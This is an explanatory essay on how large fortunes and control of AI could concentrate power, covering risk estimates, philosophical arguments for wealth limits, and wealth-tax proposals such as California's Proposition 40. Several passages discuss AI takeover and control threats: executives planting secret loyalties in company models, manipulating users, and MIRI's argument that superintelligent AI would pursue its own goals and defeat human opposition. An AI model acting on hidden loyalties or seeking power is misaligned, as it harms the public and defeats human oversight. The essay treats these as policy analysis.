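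Replacing people with AI is harder than it sounds. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, writes that autocrats have long faced the problem that their most able subordinates are also the most dangerous, so they tend to pick loyal mediocrities and then govern badly. AI offers a way to watch officials more closely or do without them, but officials can resist. China's Zero Trust system, which compared government databases to find signs of corruption, had identified 8,721 officials by 2019, according to the South China Morning Post. Several local governments had switched it off by then. The AI may also be less obedient than its owner expects. Gunitsky illustrates this with a Stanisław Lem story in which a suspicious king merges himself with his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but then his own dreams start plotting against him.

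Human refusal is an unreliable protection even without advanced AI. SpaceX's staff carried out the Starlink order in 2022, apparently without delay. Refusal works best against orders that are plainly illegal or shocking and that need many people at once, as in Seoul. If advanced AI removed this protection, the loss would be greatest for those orders.

For a coup, control over AI matters more than wealth. Even a chief executive with no shares could give the company's AI secret instructions, which an heir with $900 billion in index funds would have no way to do. A rich person can rent AI workers, but rented AI follows its developer's rules and can refuse a customer. If AI workers replaced employees, the power to refuse would pass from millions of people to the few companies that decide what their models will do. Openly available models would leave even those companies with little control, because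 a rich owner could retrain a copy to follow any order.

Amodei similarly fears that military AI could leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He ranks AI companies only fourth among the dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI, and undemocratic countries that host large data centres, because companies lack a state's legitimacy, police and army, and much of what they would need to do for a coup would be illegal or look very suspicious. But he says they could still use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of users. He also concedes that it is awkward for him to write about this as the head of an AI company.

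### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. This is one researcher's estimate, and it assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

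Most of the 23 percent involves heads of government. The most likely routes are an autocracy gaining the lead in AI over democratic countries, or an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8 percent. The main reason this figure is low, according to nonplus, is that the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

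The 8 percent figure understates how much could depend on founders, because a founder could also help an elected leader seize power. A president who needed one company's AI to do this would need the cooperation of whoever controlled that company. At SpaceX that is Musk alone, while at Anthropic several founders would have to agree.

Both figures also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment works. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of that would multiply by 0.4 and get about 9 percent for all the routes and 3 percent for company leaders alone. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for deciding how worried to be.

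A larger group of experts has judged a broader risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, saw what the others had written, and could then change their answers. This process is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding and to stop famous participants from swaying the rest. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of those in their own field.

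Experts rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 out of 5, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. It ranked fourth, just behind three risks that each scored 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 (95 percent confidence interval, 12 to 25 percent). They put the chance at 11 percent if practical, affordable countermeasures were taken. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 percent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks worried more of them, at 26.8 percent.

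The 18 percent covers more than the chance that a founder takes over. The definition includes any group that gathers power and resources through owning or having access to strong AI, including states, and it also includes rising inequality. A million deaths would count as a catastrophe, but so would $100 billion of financial damage, and Anthropic lost nearly five times that in market value in four trading days in November. The experts presumably had something worse in mind than a brief drop in share prices, but the survey cannot show how many of them were thinking of economic losses and how many of the end of democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

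The survey is better evidence that the concern is common among people who study AI. One participant called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn of the risks, because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. That reasoning would apply even if no founder were rich, because it is about companies.

### Who would receive the gains

AI makes its owners rich only if they keep a good part of what it earns. Competition could prevent that. If several companies sell similar models, each must cut prices to keep customers, and the gains go to users. This has happened so far. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

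Earlier inventions followed the same pattern. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

A small fraction of a huge gain can make a few people extremely rich. If AI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy and its developers kept 2.2 percent, they would earn $220 billion a year. At 20 times earnings, investors would value those profits at $4.4 trillion. A founder who owned 40 percent of the business, as Musk does of SpaceX, would have a stake worth almost $1.8 trillion. Competition also moves some of the gains to other owners, such as chipmakers and landlords, and cheap goods help only people who have income to buy them.

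Cheap AI could strengthen citizens in other ways. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that voters could use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and against their earlier statements. This now takes time and expertise that most voters don't have. AI could similarly help customers deal with companies and patients deal with doctors. Page also describes a bad scenario in which the state uses AI to watch everyone. His good scenario depends partly on who supplies the agents. If most voters check facts with models from three companies, the people who control those companies could influence the answers, as the Grok episodes showed on a smaller scale.

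### Whether governments could step in

The Forethought estimates depend on governments being able to stop a company. Russia and China have both acted against companies controlled by very rich men, whose wealth gave them little protection. In October 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and the state took over most of his oil company, Yukos, through tax claims. In November 2020 China's financial regulators halted the $37 billion share offering of Jack Ma's company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Ma had criticised the regulators days earlier. He later gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from over 50 percent to about 6.

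A democracy would have to use laws and courts to address the risk from very large AI fortunes. It could tax AI profits or take a public share of them. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

Tax revenue would replace people's lost income more easily than their lost leverage. It could also worsen the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the state would depend on AI profits for revenue. A government could collect every dollar that an AI company earned and still leave its citizens as powerless as before. Whether this happens probably depends on whether citizens can still remove the government, so the evidence from Norway is encouraging, unlike that from autocracies.

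A government may also find it hard to act against a company it depends on. In 2025 US officials found most of their contracts with SpaceX, a rocket company, too important to cancel, and a government could come to depend even more on an AI company. Amodei writes that building data centres already accounts for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the companies it should supervise. If the army came to depend on one company's AI, the government might no longer be able to act against that company, so it would need to act before then.

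A reader of Cotra's article, posting as Linch, thinks that the state is much more likely to nationalise an AI company than to be overpowered by one, and that the executive branch would then decide whom the AI obeys. In that case, society would depend on a president instead of a founder. Most of the risk in the Forethought estimates already involves a head of government, so nationalisation might well increase the total risk.

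Cotra prefers rules that stop anyone from having exclusive control. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that no owner could keep the best one private. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with safeguards against a chief executive secretly changing this. Outsiders would check compliance. Davidson and colleagues also propose audits for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would help only if their models did not share the same fault.

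### If nobody controls the AI

All three mechanisms assume that AI does what its owner wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, rejects that assumption in *The Problem* (2024). Its researchers expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds AI smarter than people this decade. They argue that such AI would pursue goals of its own, that current methods would very probably give it the wrong ones, and that it could overcome any human opposition. If they are right, it would make little difference whether Musk, seven founders or a government owned the company, because the owner would lose control along with everyone else.

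The Forethought estimates assume that alignment works. The more likely misalignment is, the smaller the chance that any owner will get to use superintelligence, so someone who shares MIRI's view should worry less about fortunes and more about whether anyone builds it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that rogue AI could overthrow governments by force and thinks seizing such power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. He recommends concentrating on nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in the armed forces. Some of the obstacles he sees would presumably also face a founder with obedient AI.

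Precautions against the two dangers partly overlap. An audit that can find a secret loyalty to a chief executive also has a good chance of finding a goal that nobody intended, and keeping people in charge of weapons helps against both dangers. But the precautions conflict over competition, because several equally strong companies would make it harder for one founder to dominate, while Cotra notes that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe.

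## The moral case for an upper limit on wealth

Limitarianism is the view that no one's wealth should exceed some upper limit. The political philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the word in a paper she began in 2012 and published in 2017, but proposals to limit what a person may own are more than two thousand years old. Most of the moral arguments for a limit would apply even if no institution depended on any rich person. Someone who worries only about such dependence may therefore need a very different limit, perhaps on something other than wealth.

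### Older limits

In Plato's *Laws*, from the fourth century BC, every citizen of an imagined city receives a plot of land that he may not sell. The value of the plot is the poverty limit, and no citizen may own more than four times as much. *Introducing the Philosophy of Limitarianism* (Robeyns, 2023) recounts Plato's view that a city with both destitution and great affluence would fall into civil war. Jacobin's *Elon Musk Is a Trillionaire. Yes, That’s a Bad Thing* (2026) cites the four-to-one ratio against Musk. The ratio works badly in a modern economy because many American households own nothing, so a cap of four times their wealth would be zero. Even four times the median household's net worth would be less than $800,000.

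Roman law limited one kind of property rather than total wealth. According to tradition, a law of 367 BC barred anyone from occupying more than 500 iugera of public land, about 125 hectares, though some historians date the figure later. The historian Livy writes that Licinius Stolo, who helped propose the law, was fined for breaking it. He and his son held 1,000 iugera, and he had made the son legally independent to get around the limit. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus tried to enforce the limit and give the excess land to poor citizens. A group of senators and their followers beat him to death that year, although his land commission continued for some time.

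Huey Long, a senator from Louisiana, announced his Share Our Wealth plan on the radio in February 1934. He wanted to cap fortunes at about $50 million, a figure he later lowered to less than $10 million, and to guarantee every family a home and a basic income. Critics pointed out that the fortunes above the cap were too small to pay for the guarantees. An assassin killed Long in September 1935, and Congress never adopted the plan.

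Long's first cap, $50 million in 1934, had the purchasing power of about $1.2 billion today. But it was also about 0.075 percent of that year's national output, a share that would be about $24 billion today. By that second measure, the fortune of each of Anthropic's founders would fall just under the cap.

### Robeyns's two limits

Robeyns started by asking whether the poverty line has an opposite. She calls this opposite the riches line, the level of wealth above which more money adds nothing to a person's flourishing. Money above the line is surplus money. In *Why Limitarianism?*, Robeyns (2023) explains that she means flourishing as a public standard covering only the material side of life. A political community can therefore give no weight to a collector's enjoyment of a second yacht when it sets its rules, even if that enjoyment is real.

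Robeyns and a group of sociologists asked a representative sample of Dutch people where the riches line lies, meaning the point above which a household has more than it needs. Robeyns (2019), in *What, if Anything, is Wrong with Extreme Wealth?*, reports that about 67 percent thought a household with a villa and pool, two luxury cars, a house in southern France and €500,000 in assets was above the line. When the assets were €70 million, 96.5 percent thought so. Yet most respondents were very reluctant to let the government cap wealth or pay.

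In her 2024 book, Robeyns proposes an ethical limit of about one million per person and a political limit of about ten million, and says it hardly matters whether these are in pounds, dollars or euros. The ethical limit is a matter for each person's conscience. In *No more billionaires?*, Robeyns asks people to work out how much they need for a very good life, including what they owe to relatives who cannot support themselves. The answer varies from person to person. It also depends on public services, and her figure of one million assumes a solid pension system, according to the passage quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Knowing our limits*.

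The political limit is a goal for law and institutions, so it cannot vary with each person's needs. Robeyns wants each society to choose it democratically after considering questions such as how much wealth lets a person undermine democracy and how high the limit must be to keep people innovating. She estimates €10 million for the Netherlands and suggests perhaps $20 million for the United States, because Americans have to save more for old age and medical bills. A law set at the ethical limit would ignore both incentives and differences between people, which is a good reason to keep the two limits separate.

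In *Limitarianism and Capitalism*, Robeyns (2025) describes the political limit as a "regulative ideal", a goal worth pursuing even if no society ever fully reaches it. She says it is not communism, since markets and private property would remain, but accepts that it is incompatible with today's dominant form of capitalism. Current fortunes support her point, since an Anthropic founder who gave away 80 percent of a $20 billion stake would still have 400 times the ten-million limit, and Musk has about 90,000 times the limit.

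### The democratic argument and the argument from need

Robeyns's democratic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy, nobody should have more political influence than others because they are richer.
2. Very rich people can turn money into political influence, and doing so costs them nothing that they need.
3. Laws that separate money from politics can reduce this influence but cannot remove it.
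4. So there is a reason to limit how rich people can be.

The second premise explains why the rich are so willing to spend on politics. A family that gives $1,000 to a campaign may have to give up a holiday, while Musk gave more than half a billion dollars for the midterms without having to change how he lives. Robeyns treats the conclusion as a *pro tanto* reason for a limit, meaning that other reasons could outweigh it.

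Her argument from urgent unmet needs is more direct:

1. Surplus money adds nothing to its owner's flourishing.
2. Many people have urgent needs, and governments could meet them if they had more money.
3. Meeting urgent needs matters more than satisfying desires that add nothing to anyone's flourishing.
4. So surplus money should go towards those needs.

The needs in question are extreme poverty, serious disadvantage in richer countries, and shared problems such as climate change. If none of these existed, the argument would give no reason for a limit. It also doesn't depend on how people got their money, so it applies equally to an inventor, an heir and a member of a cartel.

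The argument from need has almost no bearing on how fragile large fortunes make society. Under that argument, a lottery winner who influences nobody is still wrong to keep €50 million in the bank. A founder who gave away every surplus dollar would satisfy it completely, even while controlling a company that an army relied on.

The democratic argument comes closer to the concern about a single point of failure because it is about power, but its objection is to unequal influence, which many people can hold at once. If 10,000 families with $100 million each dominated a country's politics, they would violate political equality even if no one family were hard to replace. Robeyns added the democratic argument to her paper a year or two after she began it, and says she did not ask then whether the riches line was also the right limit for protecting democracy.

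### At the mercy of a kind person

Republican philosophers, who have no connection with the American party, offer a reason that fits the worry about founders better. They hold that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. Philip Pettit, who revived the idea in the 1990s, describes a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The master could change his mind at any time and the slave could not stop him, so Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree even if the master never interferes.

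The same reasoning applies to Starlink, which Ukrainian troops had relied on for about seven months when Musk reportedly ordered the cut in September 2022. An engineer would say the system failed that day, but on Pettit's view the troops had been in a bad position all along, even while the connection worked perfectly, because Musk could cut it off whenever he chose.

Common Dreams quotes Gabriel Zucman as objecting to trillionaires "no matter their personal virtues," which applies this idea to the size of a fortune. A trillionaire who gave only to hospitals would still decide which towns got one. But Zucman ties the danger to an amount of money, while Pettit ties it to power that others cannot control, and the two do not always go together. Someone who held a trillion dollars in index funds and never voted the shares would have great potential power but little control over anyone at present.

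The comparison with slavery is also overstated. A master had legal power over a slave's whole life, whereas Musk's customers depend on him for one service and can sue him, look for another supplier or ask a government to step in. Domination comes in degrees, and a second supplier or an enforceable contract can reduce it without taking anyone's wealth.

Icardi (2023), in *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism*, argues that such protections are too weak in politics. A government that wants to raise taxes has to consider whether rich residents will move their capital abroad, even if they have never lobbied it. Someone only slightly richer than everyone else could not pose an effective threat of this kind. Icardi borrows a comparison with disarmament, in which removing weapons works better than letting their owners keep them and forbidding their use. Limiting wealth may also be less intrusive,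 since officials would not have to monitor how rich people spend their money.

Icardi therefore sets the limit well above what citizens own on average, at the point where legal safeguards stop working. She leaves the actual level to empirical research. She also responds to Caranti and Alì (2021), who argue in *The Limits of Limitarianism* that if a democracy votes on the limit while very rich people still dominate its politics, the rich will influence the result. Icardi would make the limit a precondition of democracy, like the right to vote. This solves the problem in theory, but somebody still has to choose the number, and citizens who had no say in it could complain that they are being dominated too.

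### Protecting politics directly

Many people who accept that money should not buy power think a cap on wealth is the wrong tool. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1983 that inequality in one area of life is a problem mainly when it spills over into another. On this view, a country should prevent this with campaign finance laws, rules against corruption and strong public broadcasting. Dean Machin has suggested giving the super-rich a choice between losing some of their political rights and paying a 100 percent tax on the wealth that makes them super-rich.

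Robeyns replies that the rich exert much of their influence outside the institutions that such laws can regulate. Someone who had given up the right to vote could still fund a think tank or have dinner with a minister. Musk's control of X raises the same problem, since campaign finance rules do not cover how a platform ranks its posts.

Volacu and Dumitru (2018), in *Assessing Non-intrinsic Limitarianism*, argue that a cap on wealth would not secure political equality. They imagine a society in which everyone has exactly €100,000. One person spends it on a holiday, while others pool theirs to influence politics and end up with far more say. Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, answers that a cap only has to help, alongside other laws, and that it would also make political spending a more equal sacrifice.

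Pooling donations would be much harder than writing one cheque. Under a $10 million cap, matching the $515 million that Musk gave for the midterms would take 52 people at the cap giving everything they owned, or 5,150 each giving 1 percent. Thousands of donors would have to agree on a cause, but the cause could survive if one of them died or changed their mind. So even if a cap left rich people as a group with too much influence, it would reduce dependence on any one of them.

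Direct protection works better against some of the failures in the Musk cases. A Senate confirmation requirement might have kept him out of DOGE regardless of his wealth. But neither campaign finance laws nor public broadcasting would have helped the Ukrainian troops who lost their connection, because the order had nothing to do with elections.

### The incentive to build companies

If the law took everything above a limit, people near the limit would have less reason to work, invest or start another company. Volacu and Dumitru add that rich donors who now fund climate work or democracy groups abroad would no longer have the money to do so. According to the Prindle Institute, Sam Altman made a similar complaint on X on 4 July 2025, saying he would "rather hear from candidates" about giving everyone what billionaires have than about eliminating billionaires.

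Robeyns accepts that lost revenue would damage her argument from urgent needs. If taking everything above a limit raises less money than a lower tax rate would, people who care about those needs should prefer the lower rate. The democratic argument is less vulnerable, because political equality might be worth some lost revenue. The two arguments can therefore support different policies, and someone who accepts both has to decide which matters more.

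Timmer thinks a better design could avoid much of the loss. One scheme would let founders leave a fortune to their children but make it harder for the children to pass on the same money. This would shrink old fortunes while still giving founders a reason to build. But it would do little about the fortunes of today's AI founders, who made their own money.

The Economist defended large fortunes in April 2026 by arguing that the mega-rich have spread important technologies. National Memo's *No, We Don't Need Billionaires -- Or Gross Inequality -- For Prosperity And Progress* (2026) calls this argument largely tautological. People who spread a successful technology usually get rich from it, so their wealth does not show that the prospect of riches was necessary. Anthropic's founders still go to work after promising to give away four-fifths of their shares, though they keep their votes, which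 may matter more to them than the money.

Early funding is a harder problem for a low cap. Under a $10 million cap, Musk could not have put $100 million of his own money into SpaceX, however keen he was to build rockets. Groups of investors or public agencies might have funded it instead, but they tend to avoid projects that most of their members consider foolish. This is a serious objection to Robeyns's figure, but a $10 billion cap would still have allowed his investment.

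### Entitlement

Robert Nozick gave the classic libertarian reply to any such limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to start with whatever distribution of money they think is just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Everyone paid willingly from money that was rightfully theirs, so Nozick sees no injustice in the result. To enforce a limit, the state would have to keep stopping people from spending their money as they choose, or keep taking the money from those who receive it.

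In an interview that Stewart-Williams reproduces in *In Praise of Billionaires*, Flanigan and Freiman argue that billionaires who made their money in the market did so by offering people something new or cheaper. Most of Anthropic's customers and SpaceX's investors also chose freely to deal with those companies.

Robeyns answers that nobody deserves a great fortune, because talent, upbringing and the work of earlier generations are matters of luck. This does not really address Nozick's argument, which is that the fans were free to pay Chamberlain, not that he deserved his height. Prospect's *Should we ban billionaires?* has a better reply, that nobody could become a billionaire without "an obliging political and financial order". SpaceX's shares are worth so much partly because courts enforce contracts and the law protects shareholders from the company's debts. If the public writes those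 rules, it can presumably change them. Flanigan and Freiman (2022), in *Wealth Without Limits*, reject one version of this reply, that public investment entitles officials to demand a return through taxes.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the fans in the Chamberlain story may have been thinking only about basketball when they paid, and not about the power their money would give one man over everyone else, including people who never bought a ticket. Cohen thought that preventing such power could justify a limit on what a person holds, however fairly they acquired it. Similarly, people who bought a Tesla in 2015 did not agree to let its chief executive run a government task force ten years later.

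Nozick accepted a limit on property rights that resembles the worry about single points of failure. He wrote that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. But he allowed a researcher who invents a new drug to refuse to sell it, since the sick are no worse off than if the drug had never existed. Starlink looks more like the drug, because Ukraine would have had no such network without SpaceX. It becomes more like the water hole as customers give up their alternatives. An army that scrapped its own radios because it trusted Starlink would be worse off after losing access than if the service had never existed.

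### Private fortunes as a check on the state

Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman feared the state more than they feared the rich. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that a millionaire, even one who employs you, has much less power over you than a minor official who can call on the force of the state. Friedman added in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that dissidents need patrons, and that under capitalism they have to persuade only a few rich people to fund their ideas, as Marx persuaded Friedrich Engels. If the state controlled all large sums, its critics would have to ask it for money.

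A $10 million cap would make such patronage harder. Jeff Bezos paid $250 million for The Washington Post in 2013. Under the cap, buying it would have taken the entire wealth of at least 25 people. A newspaper with thousands of small owners or subscribers might be more independent, but it takes longer to set up, and there may be little time to do so when a country is losing its freedom.

Friedman's argument depends on having many patrons who disagree. It gives no reason to prefer one fortune of $900 billion to 900 fortunes of $1 billion, and a dissident would probably find a backer more easily among the 900. So it is an argument against a low cap on wealth, and may even support a very high one.

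Large fortunes also check a government only if their owners can safely oppose it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky and Jack Ma could not, and in 2025 Musk failed to stop Trump's tax bill. After the two men quarrelled, officials found they could not cancel most of SpaceX's contracts, so Musk kept some independence from the president. But he kept it because the government needed his rockets, so in this case the check on the state was also the single point of failure.

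Flanigan and Freiman think that company leaders are usually more accountable to the public than government officials are. This is plausible for someone who runs a supermarket, because customers can shop elsewhere. It is much less so for a founder who controls most of the shareholder votes and has no close competitor, whereas a president eventually has to leave office.

Hayek's worry is most convincing on the question of where the excess wealth goes. If Musk had to surrender his SpaceX shares to the US government, the president's appointees could direct the company that launches the country's military satellites. This could make matters worse, because Forethought estimates that heads of government account for most of the risk of extreme power concentration. If he instead had to sell the shares to thousands of owners, no new centre of power would arise, although the firm would need different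 rules for choosing its managers.

### The limit that fragility supports

Harel Ben Shahar (2025), in *Limitarianism and Relative Thresholds*, argues that the reason for limiting wealth must determine where the limit lies. Robeyns has come to a similar position, partly in reply to *The Limits of Limitarianism* (Huseby 2022), which objects that large gaps in wealth, rather than surplus money as such, threaten political equality. Robeyns agreed that the democratic argument may need a limit relative to what others have. So if the only reason for a limit is that institutions depend on one person, the limit should lie where that dependence begins.

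A $10 million fortune is far too small for any national institution to depend on. Giving away 5 percent of it a year would provide $500,000, which could keep a food bank open but not a hospital system. Democracy Journal's *Should Billionaires Exist?* includes an essay by Amy Hanauer and Igor Volsky, who call extreme wealth a public threat and point to 300,000 households with $40 trillion between them, or about $133 million each. Hanauer and Volsky may well be right that these households have too much influence as a group, but almost none of them would be hard to replace individually.

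The larger a donor's share of an institution's funding, the harder that donor is to replace. If a donor who supplies a fraction s of the money disappears, the others must increase their giving by s/(1 − s) to replace it. If the donor supplied a tenth, the others must give 11 percent more, which they could probably manage. The increase is 100 percent if the donor supplied half, and 900 percent if the donor supplied nine-tenths.

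Even Musk would be replaceable across American charity as a whole. If he gave away 5 percent of a $900 billion fortune each year, or $45 billion, other donors could make up for losing him by giving about 8 percent more than the roughly $590 billion that Americans gave in 2024. A small field is much more exposed to losing a donor, as some of the FTX Future Fund's grantees found. Reserves and a second donor would help such a field more than a national cap on wealth would.

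A wealth limit based on what one person could do alone would also be higher than Robeyns's. Cooling the planet with sulphate particles might cost a little over $2 billion a year. Someone with $1 billion could not pay for the first year, and someone who earned 5 percent on their wealth and spent only the return would need more than $40 billion to pay for it indefinitely.

These sums are a reason to set the limit relative to the size of the economy. Zucman (2026) finds in *J’ai une bonne nouvelle à vous annoncer* that about 3,000 households now hold wealth equal to 17 percent of world output, up from 3 percent for the same fraction of households in 1987. A relative limit would rise as the economy grew, whereas a fixed one would gradually become stricter. The table compares several possible limits, using US output of $32.56 trillion. The last two are round numbers for illustration, since nobody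 has worked out at what level of wealth dependence begins.

| Limit | Amount today | Share of US annual output | Who is above it among Musk, Ellison, Huang and Anthropic's founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns's ethical limit | $1 million | 0.000003% | All of them |
| Robeyns's political limit | $10 million | 0.00003% | All of them |
| Long's first cap, as a share of output | $24 billion | 0.075% | Musk, Ellison and Huang |
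| A thousandth of output | $33 billion | 0.1% | Musk, Ellison and Huang |
| A hundredth of output | $326 billion | 1% | Musk |

A limit based on wealth would still miss some of the clearest cases. Sam Bankman-Fried's $16 billion was only about 0.06 percent of US output in 2022. The Starlink order did not require a fortune. At any of the three higher limits, Anthropic's founders could keep every share they own and the deciding vote over one of the leading AI companies.

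Marquis (2026), in *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease*, supports wealth taxes but argues that wealth will keep concentrating until governments confront corporate power directly. The fragility argument leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. It supports limiting control before limiting wealth, so that no one person can decide alone whether to keep running a service that others cannot quickly replace. Such a rule would apply to a salaried chief executive as much as to a founder, but not to an heir whose fortune is in index funds.

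A very high cap on wealth could still be useful as a second safeguard, because a rich person can buy control faster than regulators can respond. Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and owned it by the end of October. A cap of 0.1 percent of U.S. output would have been about $26 billion that year, so he would have needed partners or lenders to put up at least $18 billion of the $44 billion price.

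## Taxes that would shrink or cap large fortunes

A yearly wealth tax puts a ceiling on a fortune only if the tax rate is higher than the fortune's growth rate. Suppose a fortune W grows at rate r, and its owner pays tax at rate t on everything above a threshold T. Each year the fortune gains rW and loses t(W − T). It stops growing when the gain equals the tax, which happens at

W = tT / (t − r)

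If fortunes grow by 7 percent a year and wealth above $1 billion is taxed at 10 percent a year, the ceiling is about $3.3 billion. Fortunes move towards that level whether they start above or below it. If the tax rate is lower than the growth rate, there is no ceiling, because the gain exceeds the tax however large the fortune becomes.

An annual 2 percent tax on a fortune that grows at 7 percent a year cuts its growth rate to about 5 percent, so the fortune still doubles, but in about 14 years instead of 10. A one-time 5 percent levy sets the fortune back about nine months, and it then grows as fast as before.

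Even a tax that sets a ceiling would shrink the largest fortunes slowly. At a 10 percent rate and 7 percent growth, the gap between a fortune and the ceiling shrinks by about 3 percent a year. Musk's $900 billion fortune would still be worth about $670 billion after ten years and would take about 23 years to halve.

These results depend heavily on r. The 7 percent figure is the average annual growth of billionaire wealth since the 1980s given in *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act* (Jimenez 2025), the text of a tax that Californians voted on in November 2026. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman 2026) estimates that the wealth of the richest 0.0002 percent of families grew by 6.9 percent a year after inflation between 1982 and 2026, and by 8.5 percent in California. Those figures track whichever families were richest at the time, so the typical fortune probably grew more slowly. Growth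 has been much faster during the AI boom, with the wealth of California's billionaires rising 144 percent in the three years to the end of 2025, or about 35 percent a year. At that pace, a 10 percent tax would not cap a fortune, and a one-time 5 percent levy would take away about two months of growth.

### From 2 percent to 90 percent

In 2024 Gabriel Zucman proposed to the G20 governments that every billionaire pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. Income tax would count towards this minimum, so someone who paid 0.5 percent of their wealth in income tax would owe another 1.5 percent. He estimated that the tax would raise $200 to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people.

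France came closest to adopting it. In February 2025 the National Assembly passed a version for fortunes above €100 million, but the Senate rejected it in June. Left-wing members tried again during the autumn budget debate, and on 31 October the Assembly voted the tax down by 228 to 172. France's old wealth tax had exempted the business assets of owners who ran their own companies, while Zucman's tax would have included them. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, said he could not pay because his wealth was in shares he had not sold. Zucman replied that founders could hand over shares instead.

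A 2 percent tax could still greatly shrink the biggest fortunes over several generations. In the earlier example of random growth, billionaires' fortunes grew 4 percent a year faster than the economy, and the largest of 4,000 was typically about $250 billion. If the tax reduced that advantage to 2 percent and nothing else changed, the largest would eventually be about $16 billion. A founder could still pass that level, but very few people would get far above it before they died or lost their money.

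In *Capital and Ideology* (2019), Thomas Piketty suggested a yearly wealth tax with rates high enough to work as a cap. It would take 10 percent of fortunes of 100 times the average, 60 percent at 1,000 times and 90 percent at 10,000 times. Average wealth in the United States is around $540,000 per adult, so the 90 percent rate would begin at about $5.4 billion. If share prices held, Musk would have $90 billion left after one year and $9 billion after two. But hundreds of billionaires would have to sell trillions of dollars of shares at once. By comparison, SpaceX's record listing raised only $75 billion. Share prices would presumably collapse, and the state would collect far less than 90 percent of today's values.

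US federal proposals fall between these two. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a 5 percent yearly tax on the country's 938 billionaires, according to The Washington Times (2026). Part of the money would pay $3,000 to every person in households that earn $150,000 or less. If fortunes grew at 7 percent a year before the tax, they would still grow by 2 percent after it. If growth slowed to 4 percent, the tax would cap them at about $5 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren has long proposed a tax of 2 percent above $50 million and 3 percent above $1 billion. Senator Ron Wyden would instead tax billionaires each year on the rise in value of their traded shares, at the top capital gains rate of 23.8 percent. A tax like this cannot cap a fortune, because it takes only a fraction of the growth.

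| Proposal | Rate on the largest fortunes | What happens to a fortune that grows 7% a year before the tax |
|---|---|---|
| California's Proposition 40 | 5%, once | Loses about nine months of growth |
| Wyden | 23.8% of each year's gain | Doubles in 13 years |
| Zucman | 2% a year | Doubles in 14 years |
| Warren | 3% a year | Doubles in 17 years |
| Sanders | 5% a year | Doubles in 35 years |
| Illustration above | 10% a year | Shrinks slowly towards $3.3 billion |
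| Piketty | Up to 90% a year | Loses most of its value in the first year |

None of the federal bills is likely to become law soon, since President Trump could veto them. If one did pass, the courts might strike it down. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a wealth tax is direct.

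### California's Proposition 40

Proposition 40 was the first serious attempt by an American state to tax founders' paper wealth. A healthcare workers' union, SEIU-UHW, put it on the ballot to replace federal money that Congress had cut from Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for poorer residents. Emmanuel Saez advised on its design without pay. The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and had at least $1 billion at the end of that year. About 250 people qualified, with a combined net worth of over $2 trillion, according to the California Budget Center. The act reserved 90 percent of the money for healthcare and most of the rest for education and food aid.

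Musk would have paid nothing because he lives in Texas, and Larry Ellison declared Florida his home in 2023. Jensen Huang, who was worth $133 billion in early December, would have owed about $6.7 billion. He had said he would stay in California even if the tax passed (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's founders would have owed about $1 billion each if they all live in the state. Their pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares would not have reduced their bills, because the act counted only legally enforceable pledges made by 15 October 2025.

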